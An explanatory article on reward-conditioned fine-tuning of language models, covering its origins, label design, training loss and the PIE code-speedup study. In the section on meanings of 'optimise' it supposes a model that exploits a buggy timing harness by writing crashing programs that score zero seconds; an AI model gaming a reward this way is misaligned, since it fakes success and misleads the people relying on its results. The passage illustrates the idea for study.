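# Reward-conditioned fine-tuning of language models and what it learns from scalar rewards

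## What is reward-conditioned fine-tuning?

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning is a method of training a language model on outputs of mixed quality. Each training output has a numerical score, the reward, and its prompt includes that score (or the band it falls in) as a reward label. The model learns, by ordinary supervised training, to produce each output given its label. At generation time the user supplies a target label, usually the highest one. The method grew out of research on games and simulated robots around 2019. Its best-known use in code optimisation is in *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (2023), the PIE study, which tagged programs by how fast they run.

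### One slow program and three rewrites

Suppose a program takes 8 seconds to check whether a list of 10,000 numbers contains a duplicate, because it compares every number with every other. Three programmers rewrite it. The first tidies the inner loop, which cuts the time to 6.4 seconds. The second notices that the program compares each pair twice and removes the repetition, which cuts the time to 4 seconds. The third writes a program that goes through the list once, puts each number into a hash table (a structure that finds an entry almost instantly) and stops if the number is already there. This takes 0.02 seconds. If the reward is the speedup over the original, the rewrites score 1.25, 2 and 400.

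Filtered fine-tuning would keep only the rewrite that scored 400 and train the model to reproduce it. This method uses the reward only to select the training data.

Standard reinforcement learning would hardly need the three rewrites. The model would write its own attempts at speeding up the program, a test harness would time them, and the training algorithm would adjust the model to make faster attempts more likely, repeating this over many rounds. If the model wrote these same three rewrites, the algorithm would reinforce the one scoring 400 by far the most.

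Reward-conditioned fine-tuning would keep all three examples, with "speedup: 1.25", "speedup: 2" and "speedup: 400" written in front of them. To speed up a new slow program, the user writes "speedup: 400" above it, hoping the model has learned what distinguishes a 400 from a 2. But from three examples, the model might learn only to associate the highest label with hash tables, and add one to a program that gains nothing from it.

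### Language models, rewards and policies

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the tokens so far (words or pieces of words), it gives a probability for every possible next token, and the probability of a whole text is the product of these:

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

The model generates text by drawing one token at a time from these distributions. Any text placed in front, including a prompt or a reward label, changes the probabilities of what follows.

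In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule giving the probability of each action or output in each situation, so a language model is a policy. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on pairs of a prompt x and a reference output y. The quantity to reduce is the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is

−log π(y | x)

where π is the policy. If the model gives the reference output a probability of one in a thousand, the loss is 6.9; if training raises that to one half, the loss falls to 0.69. The reward appears nowhere in this formula. Train on the three rewrites without labels and each pulls as hard as the others, so a model that fits the data perfectly writes each of them a third of the time.

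Reinforcement learning has a different objective, the average reward of outputs that the model itself produces. The simplest way to raise it is the policy gradient. The model samples an output y, something scores it with a reward r(x, y), and the algorithm moves the model's parameters along

r(x, y) × ∇log π(y | x)

which is the direction that makes y more probable, scaled by the reward. Most practical versions replace the raw reward with the advantage, meaning how much better the output scored than expected, so that disappointing outputs become less probable.

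Supervised fine-tuning already resembles reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) rewrites the supervised update as a policy gradient whose reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference output and 0 for anything else. The update also includes a weight of 1/π, where π is the probability the model gives the reference output, so the weight grows very large when that probability is low.

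The reward can come from a second model instead of a stopwatch. In the recipe that Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers first train this model on people's comparisons between texts, then use its scores as rewards. In games and robotics, rewards usually arrive step by step, and their sum over an attempt is called the return. A program gets only one reward, when it is finished, so for code the reward and the return are the same.

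Training data can be online or offline. Online data comes from the model during training, as it generates outputs, receives scores and generates more. Offline data is a fixed collection that people or other models produced beforehand, such as an archive of contest submissions. Offline learning is harder in one respect, because the model can't get a score for an output that isn't in the collection. Reward-conditioned training works with either kind of data, and the simplest case is a single round of training on an archive.

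### Every output is a correct answer to some request

An old reason to doubt that supervised learning could do what reinforcement learning does is that a supervised example contains the right answer, while a reward only grades the answer that someone gave. If a program takes 4 seconds to run, for example, you can't tell from that timing that a hash table would have taken 0.02. Andrew Barto and Thomas Dietterich wrote in 2004 about whether one could fully turn a reinforcement learning problem into a supervised one: "In general, there is no way to do this."

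Reward-conditioned fine-tuning makes poor attempts usable as supervised examples by putting each attempt's reward in its prompt. Kumar, Peng and Levine (2019), in *Reward-Conditioned Policies*, observed that an attempt with a mediocre score still shows exactly how to get that score. For example, a program rewrite that scored 1.25 is a poor answer to "make this program as fast as possible" but a correct answer to "make this program 1.25 times as fast". The trainer can therefore use every recorded attempt, and hopes the model will generalise from the requests in the data to a request for a higher reward.

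The algorithm alternates between two steps. First, the policy acts with a target reward as an extra input, and the software records each attempt with the reward it actually earned, not the target. Second, supervised training maximises log π(a | s, Z), the log-probability of the action a in situation s given the recorded value Z. Z was either the return or the advantage, and the advantage worked much better. On standard control tasks, the advantage version matched or beat PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, but both versions trailed the best reinforcement learning algorithms of the time.

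The offline test is more informative about fine-tuning on an archive. Kumar and colleagues trained on a million recorded steps from a half-trained policy. Using advantages as labels produced a policy that outperformed the one that had generated the data, while using plain returns did about as well as copying the data without labels. So adding a label to the input doesn't guarantee improvement, and the result depends a good deal on what the label measures.

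### Where the idea came from

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) proposed nearly the same method at about the same time, in broader terms. Conventional methods predict reward from actions, whereas this one takes the desired reward as an input and produces actions. The inputs are commands of the form "get so much reward within so much time". The training examples come from past behaviour, since any stretch of it shows how to earn the reward it earned in the time it took. One attempt of 1,000 steps contains roughly half a million such examples. Schmidhuber expected a system trained this way to extrapolate to commands for more reward in less time than it had ever achieved.

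*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) presents a working version and shows the mechanism with a toy case. From the start, one action earns 2 points but leads to a place where the only move loses 1 point. Another action earns 1 point and ends the game. If asked for 2 points in one step, the system should take the first action. If asked for 1 point in one step, it should take the second. If asked for 1 point in two steps, it should take the first, because 2 − 1 = 1. A lookup table of past attempts can answer all three requests, and a neural network replaces the table when there are too many situations to list.

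On larger tasks the results were mixed. The method beat two standard algorithms on a video game about dodging fireballs, but it learned to balance a double pendulum much more slowly than competing algorithms. When the experimenters withheld all reward until the end of each attempt, the conventional algorithms became unstable or failed, while the upside-down version kept much of its performance. Srivastava and colleagues noted that the method "does not formally maximize expected returns". They pushed it towards high scores by other means, such as keeping only the best attempts in its training memory.

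Labels had also come into use separately in work on text. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a language model of 1.63 billion parameters on text preceded by control codes, short markers for the source or topic. Some of the codes were scores. After "Reviews Rating: 5.0" the model produced a review calling a hair product the best thing the reviewer had used, and after "Reviews Rating: 1.0" it produced a complaint about a complete waste of money. These scores have the form of reward labels. However, an Amazon rating grades the product, so the top code brings out praise, but there is no reason to expect better writing. The model reproduces whatever went with the label in its training data, so a high label yields good output only if it went with good output there.

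*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) made the approach popular. It trained the architecture behind the GPT language models on records of play, written as a repeating sequence of return still to come, situation and action. To use the model, a person enters a desired return and the model produces an action. The software then subtracts the reward that action earned from the desired return, and the model produces the next action. Earlier methods estimated the value of situations or computed policy gradients, whereas Decision Transformer, according to the abstract, "simply outputs the optimal actions".

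Experiments give uneven support to the claim that a model asked for a high return will act optimally. The strongest support comes from a small graph, where a model trained only on random walks found shortest paths when asked for the highest possible return. In a puzzle where the player must pick up a key early to open a door much later, random play succeeded 3.1% of the time, while a model trained on 1,000 random attempts succeeded 71.8% of the time and one trained on 10,000 succeeded 94.6% of the time. On four Atari games, where 100 stands for a professional player's score, the model scored 267.5 on Breakout and 106.1 on Pong, but only 15.4 on Qbert and 2.5 on Seaquest, which are far from optimal.

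Chen and colleagues also tested whether the poor data was worth keeping. On the Atari games, where they used only 1% of the available records, copying just the best tenth of the data scored 28.5 on Breakout and 2.5 on Pong, far below Decision Transformer, which was trained with labels. Copying all the data without labels scored 138.9 and 85.2, so a large part of the gain came from the extra data and the rest from the labels. On simulated robots, where data was plentiful, copying the best tenth did about as well as Decision Transformer (an average of 56.7 against 56.1).

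The claim of optimality nevertheless spread into teaching material. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the user set the reward input to its maximum "to obtain the best action". *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) had already made the more modest claim that the model predicts which action usually came before the desired outcome, given that the outcome will happen. An action that often precedes success may not be the best way to achieve it.

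The idea is still in use. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot model on good and bad attempts, with the words "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" in its input. They chose labels over weighting the data by quality because weighting ends up ignoring much of the data. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight, and the full method more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks. That method also included fresh practice and human corrections, so the labels alone don't explain these results.

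### Three meanings of "optimise"

Much of the disagreement about these systems comes from the verb "optimise". In one sense, the training procedure optimises because it adjusts parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss. All supervised learning does this, even when a model is trained to reproduce slow programs, so optimisation in this sense doesn't imply that the model's programs will be fast.

In another sense, a system optimises if its outputs score higher than the data it learned from. This can be measured, but the result depends on whether the outputs are compared with the average of the data or with its best example, which is much harder to beat. The key-and-door model clearly beat the average of its random data. It did not find a route better than the best one in the data, though the task left almost no room to do so.

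In the strongest sense, the model pursues reward, choosing its outputs because of the score they will get. Suppose the timing harness has a bug and reports zero seconds for any program that crashes. A model that pursues reward would start writing programs that crash once it learned of the bug, whereas a model that has only learned what fast programs look like would keep using hash tables. The two models could have the same loss if the bug never showed up in the training data.

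Srivastava and colleagues asked a trained agent for a range of scores in a moon-landing game, and the scores it achieved had a correlation of about 0.98 with the scores they requested. The agent generally landed poorly when asked to, whereas an agent that always maximized its score would have landed well regardless of the request.

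## How is a reward turned into a label and trained on?

For program speed, reward-conditioned fine-tuning goes through these steps:

1. Collect many programs for each task, from people, models or both.
2. Run each program, check its answers and time it.
3. Convert each time into a label, such as "speed: 9/10".
4. Put the label in the prompt, next to the task description.
5. Train the model to produce the program, given the prompt.
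6. Choose a target label, usually "speed: 10/10".
7. Give the model a new task with the target label, and let it write the program.

Wu (2025) notes in *Sailing by the Stars* that rewards can also come from fixed rules, knowledge bases or tools such as compilers. The rest of the procedure stays the same.

The label has to come before the output, because the model predicts each token only from the text before it. If the label came after the program, the same training would teach the model to predict a program's speed from its code.

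### The loss

For a task x, a label ℓ and a program y, the loss is

−log π(y | x, ℓ) = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, ℓ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where the sum runs over the tokens of the program. This is the ordinary cross-entropy loss with a label added to the prompt. The reward enters only through ℓ, so a program labelled 1/10 counts for as much in training as one labelled 10/10.

The sum leaves out the label's tokens. *Chain of Hindsight Aligns Language Models with Feedback* (Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel, 2023) excluded them because training on them made the model generate worse text.

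Adding ten labels can reduce the average loss by at most log 10, or 2.30. For example, if the data contains twenty programs for a task and a model without labels writes each equally often, each program has a probability of 1/20 and the loss is 3.00. If the programs are divided evenly among ten labels, a model that uses the label perfectly gives each of the two programs under it a probability of 1/2, and the loss falls by the full 2.30, to 0.69.

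For a program of 300 tokens, this is less than 0.01 per token. The penalty for ignoring the label is therefore small, and if the model does ignore it, asking for 10/10 does not change its output. To prevent this, Kumar and colleagues multiplied a representation of the target value into each intermediate layer of their network, instead of simply adding the value to the inputs. The policies performed better on both simulated robots they tested.

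### Twenty runtimes in ten bands

Take the task of finding a duplicate in a list, and suppose that twenty correct programs are available. Sorting them by runtime and cutting the list into ten equal bands gives these labels:

| Label | Runtimes in seconds |
|---|---|
| 10/10 | 0.02, 0.03 |
| 9/10 | 0.04, 0.90 |
| 8/10 | 1.5, 1.9 |
| 7/10 | 2.2, 2.4 |
| 6/10 | 2.6, 2.9 |
| 5/10 | 3.1, 3.3 |
| 4/10 | 3.6, 3.8 |
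| 3/10 | 4.0, 4.4 |
| 2/10 | 5.1, 6.4 |
| 1/10 | 7.2, 8.0 |

The bands keep the order of the programs but not how much their running times differ. The programs that take 0.04 and 0.90 seconds share a label, although one is more than twenty times as fast as the other. The program that takes 0.03 seconds has a different label from the 0.04-second one, although a difference that small could be measurement noise.

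The number of bands determines how selective the top label is. If a model reproduced this data perfectly, its programs would average 3.2 seconds without a label. The top label would lower that average to 0.025 seconds with ten bands, but only to 1.4 seconds with two, because the faster half still includes a program that takes 2.9 seconds.

More bands also mean fewer examples of each. With twenty bands, the top label would appear on one program per task, and timing noise would often determine which one. The PIE study used ten tags.

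### The same speed, a different label

The label encodes a program's rank among the programs for the same task, not its speed. On an easier task, adding up the numbers in a list, twenty programs take between 0.001 and 0.03 seconds, and eighteen of them take less than 0.02 seconds. The program that takes exactly 0.02 seconds ranks nineteenth, so its label is 1/10. A program with the same runtime earned 10/10 on the duplicate task, and a program that takes 40 seconds on a hard route-planning task might also earn 10/10.

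The alternative is to rank all the programs for all the tasks together. Every program for adding up a list would then get a high label, and every program for planning routes a low one. The model could predict most of the label from the task description, so it would learn little from the label about what makes a program fast. A user who asked for 10/10 on route planning would also be asking for something the model never saw in training.

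Using the speedup over the original program reduces this problem, but some originals are much easier to speed up than others. Kumar and colleagues' advantage label makes a similar correction by subtracting the expected reward.

Ranking within a task has its own drawbacks. It needs several outputs for every task, and the best of twenty poor programs still gets 10/10. The labels also depend on which programs are in the collection. If someone adds ten faster programs for finding duplicates, the program that takes 0.02 seconds drops from 10/10 to 7/10, and the trainer has to relabel the whole task.

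### Raw numbers, bands and special tokens

A trainer can write the raw number in the label instead of a band, as in "speedup: 400". This preserves how far apart the rewards are and lets the user ask for a value that no training example had. But exact values seldom repeat, so the model has to learn from the digits that 400 is closer to 390 than to 40. If a user requests "speedup: 1000" and no training example reached that value, the model has to extrapolate.

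Kumar and colleagues limited how far their requests went beyond the data. They fitted a bell curve to the values seen so far, giving more weight to high ones, and at test time requested a value one standard deviation above the mean. The policies mostly achieved values similar to those requested.

A band label such as "9/10" appears many times in the data, so the model has many examples to learn its meaning from. Quark, a 2022 method, instead uses special tokens, which are new entries in the model's vocabulary that each stand for one band. A special token takes up only one position and can't be confused with anything in the task description, but it starts without any meaning and can't be used to request a reward above the top band.

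Every label is equally common when the bands are of equal size, but with fixed thresholds, such as 10/10 for any program at least 100 times as fast as the original, the top label may be rare, and it is the one the user will ask for. The trainer can compensate by giving those examples more weight. Kumar and colleagues tried weights that grew exponentially with the return or the advantage, and both versions of their method improved substantially. However, a few examples could then dominate the training, and a language model that sees the same few fast programs repeatedly may memorise them.

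Trainers can also drop the label from some of the examples, say one in ten. The same model then learns to write programs without a label:

π(y | x) = Σ p(ℓ | x) × π(y | x, ℓ)

The model's prediction without a label is the average of its predictions over all the labels, weighted by how common each label is. It gives sensible behaviour when a user supplies no label, and a baseline for the labelled predictions. But the model learns nothing about what the labels mean from training examples that have no label.

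### Labels written in words

A label can also be an instruction. In *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) had a model answer reasoning questions under the instruction "Generate a correct answer to this problem". If the answer was wrong, their software changed the instruction to "Generate a wrong answer to this problem" to match the answer. The model trained on the corrected pairs of instructions and answers, then answered more questions, and the cycle of relabelling and training repeated. For rewards with more than two values, Zhang and colleagues suggested an instruction asking for an answer that ranks at about 75% in the training data.

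A second loss is meant to stop the model from giving the same answer whatever the instruction. This loss falls as an answer's probability under its own prompt rises relative to its probability under other prompts.

On puzzles about tracking five shuffled objects, this method reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 15.6% for filtered fine-tuning. It did slightly worse on questions about a table of penguins, at 53% compared with 56%. The results also depended heavily on training details. Without a term that keeps the model's answers varied, accuracy at naming geometric shapes fell from 90.3% to 47.2%.

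*Chain of Hindsight* puts two answers in one training example. The example contains a question, then "Bad:" and a poor answer, then "Good:" and a better one. The model learns to write the better answer with the poor one in its context, and users then prompt it with "Good" to generate answers. Liu and colleagues noticed that the two answers are often similar, so the model could lower its loss by copying from the first. To discourage this, they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random during training.

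Liu and colleagues had 75 hired raters compare summaries from Chain of Hindsight with summaries from ordinary single-label training. The raters preferred Chain of Hindsight 42.3% of the time and single-label training 29.6%, with ties for the rest. Longer descriptions of the feedback added little to plain "Good" and "Bad", since about three quarters of the comparisons between the two were ties. The smallest models did slightly worse with Chain of Hindsight than with supervised fine-tuning, but larger models did better.

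Small models may do poorly partly because they copy bad examples in the prompt. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested six models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on tasks that included calling software tools. When the prompt included a call that had just failed, the probability of repeating it, measured over a fixed set of candidate calls, rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Replacing the exact call with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. These models had no Chain of Hindsight training, which might have taught them to avoid the repetition.

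*NAT* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) used one label per output to train agents, which are models that use tools such as a calculator or a search engine. GPT-3.5 attempted each problem three times. On many problems it failed every time, which left no good attempt to pair with the bad ones. The researchers therefore added a sentence to each problem asking for a solution that "correctly" or "incorrectly" answers the question, depending on whether the attempt was correct. On four sets of maths problems, the agents trained this way averaged 55.9%, against 50.1% with Chain of Hindsight. Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking, though their datasets had a pair of answers for every question.

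The choice of label words made almost no difference. In a separate test, the researchers replaced "correct" and "incorrect" with "good" and "bad", with "A" and "B", and with two random strings, and average accuracy stayed between 63% and 64%. It was still 63.3% when they labelled successful attempts "incorrect" and failed ones "correct", then asked for "incorrect" answers. After thousands of examples, the label seems to work as an arbitrary marker, regardless of the word's earlier meaning. This suggests that using a special token with no prior meaning has little disadvantage.

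Recent work has not settled on a single label format. The robot model *π*0.6* uses labels in words, the 2026 method RC-GRPO uses reward tokens, and some systems attach several labels to an output, one for each quality. Other researchers have replaced the score with a written critique. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach in which each training example contains a task, a critique of a first attempt and an improved attempt. Unlike a score such as 4/10, a critique can identify the loop that makes a program slow. However, the model may learn to follow every critique, including the wrong ones.

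### What to do with incorrect outputs

A program that crashes immediately has a short runtime, so the trainer has to check correctness before ranking by speed. The trainer can then put incorrect programs in the lowest band, give them their own label or discard them.

Putting incorrect programs in the lowest bands distorts the labels of the correct ones. Suppose twenty incorrect programs join the twenty correct ones in the duplicate task. Each band then holds four programs, and the correct ones fill the top five bands. The slowest correct program, at 8.0 seconds, rises from 1/10 to 6/10, and the top label now includes a program that takes 0.90 seconds. Giving incorrect programs a separate label, such as "incorrect", leaves the labels of the correct programs unchanged.

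Discarding incorrect outputs can waste useful training data, even if those outputs are unlabelled. In the maths experiments of Wang and colleagues, training on successful attempts alone gave an average of 51.0%. Adding the failed attempts without labels raised this to 54.9%, and adding labels raised it to 55.9%. So about four fifths of the improvement came from the extra data and one fifth from the labels.

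The labels mattered differently for a larger model with more successful attempts to learn from. Adding unlabelled failures lowered its average from 70.8% to 69.1%, while adding labelled failures raised it to 71.3%.

Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, went further and trained models only on reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, with no labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on wrong solutions to maths problems scored 66.2% on general reasoning tests, compared with 51.4% for the same model trained on correct solutions. Both versions scored 53.5% on maths. Tian and colleagues point out that many of the wrong solutions contain valid steps, and that the wrong solutions are more varied than the correct ones.

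For this reason, beating filtered fine-tuning doesn't show that a model has learned anything from its labels. The fair comparison is with a model trained on the same mixture of outputs without labels.

Some failures are more useful than others. When Wang and colleagues took failed attempts from a weaker model instead of GPT-3.5, adding them to the training data lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 52.7%, even though they were labelled. *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reports that, during a critical phase of training, an additional wrong answer can improve accuracy ten times as much as an additional right one, and that near misses are especially useful. If this carries over to code, a program that fails one test in a hundred is more useful to keep than one that doesn't compile.

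### Contrasting two labels at generation

Once a model has learned several labels, a user can do more than ask for the highest. The software can compute the next-token probabilities twice, once with the top label in the prompt and once with the bottom label, and favour the tokens that the top label makes more likely. Each token's new weight is

π(token | top) × [π(token | top) / π(token | bottom)]ʷ

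and the software rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. Setting w to 0 gives ordinary generation from the top label, and larger values exaggerate the difference between the labels. Image generators commonly use a similar technique, known as classifier-free guidance, which contrasts a prompted prediction with an unprompted one. A language model can do the same if its training included examples without labels.

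The ratio works as a built-in judge. By Bayes' rule, if the two bands are equally common, the ratio for a whole program equals the odds that the program belongs in the top band and not the bottom one. For example, suppose that the model is about to start either a hash table or a second loop, with a small chance of a stray symbol that would break the program. With w = 1, the probabilities change as follows:

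| Next token | Top label | Bottom label | After contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash table | 30% | 5% | 74.6% |
| Second loop | 69.9% | 94.999% | 21.3% |
| Stray symbol | 0.1% | 0.001% | 4.1% |

The hash table goes from less likely than the loop to much more likely. But the stray symbol also becomes about forty times as likely, because dividing one tiny probability by another can give a large ratio. Excluding tokens that are very unlikely under the top label guards against this. Contrast also doubles the number of predictions the model must make, and it doesn't help if the model ignores its labels, since every ratio is then 1.

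Zhang, Liu, Wang and their respective colleagues all generated from the positive label alone, so their results don't show whether contrast at generation helps. There is some reason for caution from a related training experiment, in which Liu and colleagues tested a version of supervised fine-tuning that also lowered the probability of poor answers. Raters preferred Chain of Hindsight's summaries to this version's by 61.7% to 21.4%, but to those from plain supervised fine-tuning by only 44.0% to 28.2%. One likely reason is that good and poor answers share most of their words, so penalising the poor ones also damages ordinary language. Contrast at generation should do less of this damage, because a word that is equally likely under both labels has a ratio of 1.

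## How well has it worked for making programs faster?

Most of the evidence comes from one study, *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* (PIE). Alexander Shypula, Aman Madaan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on pairs of slow and fast programs. For some models, they added reward labels called performance tags, which were scores from 1/10 to 10/10. With eight attempts at each test program, a model trained with tags achieved an average speedup of 5.65 times, compared with 2.71 times without them. The model trained with tags also broke more programs.

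### Pairs of slow and fast programs

The programs come from CodeNet, IBM's archive of submissions to programming contests. Contestants often get a slow solution accepted and then improve it. Shypula and colleagues sorted each programmer's accepted C++ submissions to a problem by submission time, and paired each one with every later version that cut the running time by more than 10%. For example, a programmer whose successive versions take 8, 4 and 1 seconds contributes three pairs: 8 to 4, 8 to 1 and 4 to 1.

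This produced 77,967 training pairs from 1,474 problems. The test set has 978 pairs from 41 problems that don't appear in the training data. In one of the paper's examples, the slow program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, and the fast one computes N(N+1)/2.

CodeNet's timings are unreliable. Two submissions of an identical program have recorded times that differ by a factor of 2.44. Timing on real hardware is noisy too, so the researchers ran the programs in gem5, a simulator that imitates an Intel processor in detail and gives the same time on every run. This took more than 42.8 million simulations. Curti (2025), in *An LLM-based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Code Optimization*, found no consistent runtime gains from fine-tuning on another collection of slow and fast programs, and blamed this on noisy measurements.

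CodeNet has only about four tests per problem, so the researchers added tests that a language model had generated for AlphaCode, a system for contest programming. The test problems then had a median of 104 tests each, and a program that fails any of them counts as incorrect.

They assigned the tags by ranking the optimised programs for each problem and dividing the ranking into ten equal bands. Each pair comes from one programmer, but the ranking includes everyone's programs, so a pair gets a low tag if someone cuts a program from 8 seconds to 4 when most people's solutions take under a second.

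It is not entirely clear what the ranking measures. *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits* describes a ranking of the finished programs, but the tagged prompt in its released code is named "code_opt_w_speedup_pctile", which suggests a ranking by speedup over the slow program.

The prompt begins "This is a slow program we want to optimize to score", followed by the tag. The slow program comes next, and the tag is repeated just before the model starts writing. The prompt leaves out the contest problem, so the model has to infer what the program should do from the slow code. At test time the tag is always 10/10.

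### Faster programs and more mistakes

The speedup is the old running time divided by the new one, averaged over all 978 test programs. An output that is incorrect or slower than the original counts as a speedup of 1.0, because a programmer could keep the original. Best@1 uses one output per program. Best@8 uses the fastest correct output out of eight, so a program counts as correct if at least one of the eight passes every test.

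The table shows the results for CodeLlama 7B and 13B, two open models from Meta. The "best pairs", which the study calls "high-quality", are a subset of 4,085 pairs with large speedups.

| Model | Training data | Best@1 speedup | Best@1 correct | Best@8 speedup | Best@8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | All pairs, no tags | 1.52 | 55.42% | 2.71 | 75.46% |
| 13B | All pairs, tags | 2.95 | 38.55% | 5.65 | 70.96% |
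| 13B | Best pairs, no tags | 1.43 | 70.55% | 3.43 | 85.07% |
| 7B | All pairs, no tags | 1.31 | 55.21% | 2.21 | 74.03% |
| 7B | All pairs, tags | 2.45 | 34.76% | 4.86 | 63.91% |
| 7B | Best pairs, no tags | 1.40 | 76.38% | 3.14 | 87.63% |

Before fine-tuning, the 13B model had a Best@8 speedup of only 1.03 when asked to improve a program. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, raised this to 1.15. Training all the parameters on the same pairs raised it to 2.71, and adding tags raised it to 5.65. Tags made more difference than model size, since the 7B model with tags easily beat the 13B model without them.

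These averages combine how often a model's outputs are correct with how much faster the correct ones are. The two can be separated because an incorrect output always counts as a speedup of 1.0. At Best@1, the untagged 13B model had an average speedup of 1.52 across all programs and was correct on 55.42% of them, so its correct outputs had an average speedup of 1 + 0.52/0.5542, or about 1.9. The same calculation gives about 6.1 for the tagged model.

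The share of correct outputs that were at least 10% faster than the original also rose, from 23% to 83%. The untagged model's working programs usually ran about as fast as the originals, even though every pair in the training data had shown an improvement. The tagged model may have produced correct outputs mainly for programs that were easy to speed up, which would explain part of the difference.

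Counting a broken program as a speedup of 1.0 makes sense if the programmer has good tests and can discard the failures. Without such tests, the error rates matter more. The tagged 13B model's first attempt was wrong 61% of the time, compared with 45% for the untagged model.

### Why correctness fell

Shypula and colleagues suggest that always asking for 10/10 narrows the range of optimisations available to the model for a given program. They tested this on the tagged 7B model. With six attempts at 10/10, at least one was correct for 59.95% of the programs. With two attempts each at 10/10, 9/10 and 8/10, the figure was 64.36%.

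The result fits their explanation, but it would also fit a simpler one, that an 8/10 program is easier to write than a 10/10 program. Six attempts at 8/10 would help to tell these apart. They should do worse than the mixture if the gain comes from variety, and better if it comes from easier targets. The researchers didn't report how fast the mixture's programs were, so we don't know how much speed, if any, was lost in exchange for the extra correctness.

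Every fast program in the training data had passed its tests, whatever its tag, so a model that learned the data perfectly would write correct programs at both 1/10 and 10/10. The mistakes come from imperfect learning, and they are probably more common at 10/10 because the fastest programs require bigger changes. Replacing C++'s standard input commands with faster ones affects a few lines, whereas replacing a nested loop with a formula requires working out what the loop computes.

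An error analysis in the same study gives this some support, although it covers a different model, GPT-3.5 without tags. Nearly half of that model's programs that compiled but gave wrong answers failed at least 95% of the tests. This looks more like misunderstanding the program than missing a rare case.

The researchers could also have labelled programs by correctness. CodeNet holds 197,921 submissions for the 41 test problems, and 79,080 of them gave wrong answers or ran out of time. If the training problems are similar, the researchers had plenty of failed programs they could have labelled "incorrect" and trained on, as Wang and colleagues did with failed maths solutions. A user could then have asked for a program that was both correct and fast.

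Bigger changes don't always mean more mistakes. In *A Problem-Oriented Perspective and Anchor Verification for Code Optimization*, Ye, Ma and colleagues (2024) rebuilt PIE's training set so that the slow and fast programs in a pair could come from different programmers. Most of the new pairs they sampled changed the algorithm, which was much less common in PIE. CodeLlama 13B's first attempts were correct 47.45% of the time after fine-tuning on PIE's pairs and 44.26% after fine-tuning on the new ones. For Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a newer and larger model, correctness was 46.52% with PIE's pairs and 61.55% with the new ones. A stronger model might therefore lose less correctness when asked for 10/10, but the study didn't test tags.

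Ye and colleagues also checked for mistakes without ready-made tests. Since the slow program is correct, they ran it on new inputs proposed by a model and used its outputs as the expected answers. Having a model revise the fast program against these tests raised correctness from 61.55% to 74.54% and the average speedup from 5.22× to 6.08×.

### Tags compared with better training pairs

Shypula and colleagues write that tags improved the 13B model's speedup from 3.43 to 5.65. This compares tags with filtered fine-tuning, because the 3.43 comes from the model trained on the best pairs. When both models were trained on the same data, tags improved the speedup from 2.71 to 5.65.

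The comparison with filtering is hard to interpret because the training differed in several other ways. The filtered subset is about a nineteenth the size of the full set. The researchers chose its pairs for large speedups, with at most four per problem, whereas the tags, as the paper describes them, rank the finished programs. A pair that goes from 40 seconds to 4 has a tenfold speedup, but 4 seconds may still be slow for that problem. The researchers also trained the filtered models until performance stopped improving, but trained the tagged models for a single pass through the data. A closer comparison would train a model without tags on all the pairs tagged 10/10 and no others.

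Filtering had a large advantage in correctness, but this may depend on details of the setup. Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *PerfCoder*, also fine-tuned CodeLlama 7B on PIE's high-quality data without tags. Their model's first attempts were correct 41.41% of the time, much closer to the tagged 7B model's 34.76% than to the 76.38% from filtering in the original study. Its speedup was 1.73, compared with 1.40 in the original study.

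The training set rebuilt by Ye and colleagues comes closest to a comparison with filtered data of equal size. It has as many pairs for each problem as PIE, but uses the pairs with the largest speedups across all programmers. CodeLlama 13B, trained on these pairs without tags, had a speedup of 3.23 at Best@1 and 4.89 at Best@8, compared with 2.95 and 5.65 for the tagged model in the original study. Better pairs therefore gave a slightly larger speedup than tags with one attempt, but a smaller one with eight. The two studies seem roughly comparable, because when Ye and colleagues repeated PIE's untagged training, they got 1.73 and 2.85, close to the original 1.52 and 2.71.

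This suggests that a trainer can get much of the benefit of tags by choosing faster programs for the model to imitate. Tags still have a practical advantage, because the trainer doesn't have to decide which pairs to throw away.

Yang, Lu and colleagues improved the pairs in another way. They used only each programmer's final submission as the target, and replaced it with the best-known solution if it took more than twice as long to run as that solution. They then picked 5,000 pairs that covered many kinds of optimisation. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B trained on these had a speedup of 2.11 on its first attempt, with 63.08% correct, compared with 1.98 and 42.64% when trained on PIE's high-quality data.

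They then trained the model to write out an optimisation strategy before the code. The speedup rose to 2.50, but correctness fell to 43.46%. Tags had also made CodeLlama's programs faster but more often incorrect, so this shift can happen without a reward label.

### What the PIE results leave open

Shypula and colleagues report speedups only for the 10/10 tag. They could have requested every tag from 1/10 to 10/10 and timed the results, much as Srivastava and colleagues asked their moon-landing agent for a range of scores. A steady rise in speed would show that the model had learned the scale. The published results would look the same if the model had learned only that 10/10 means a drastic rewrite and did not distinguish between the other nine tags.

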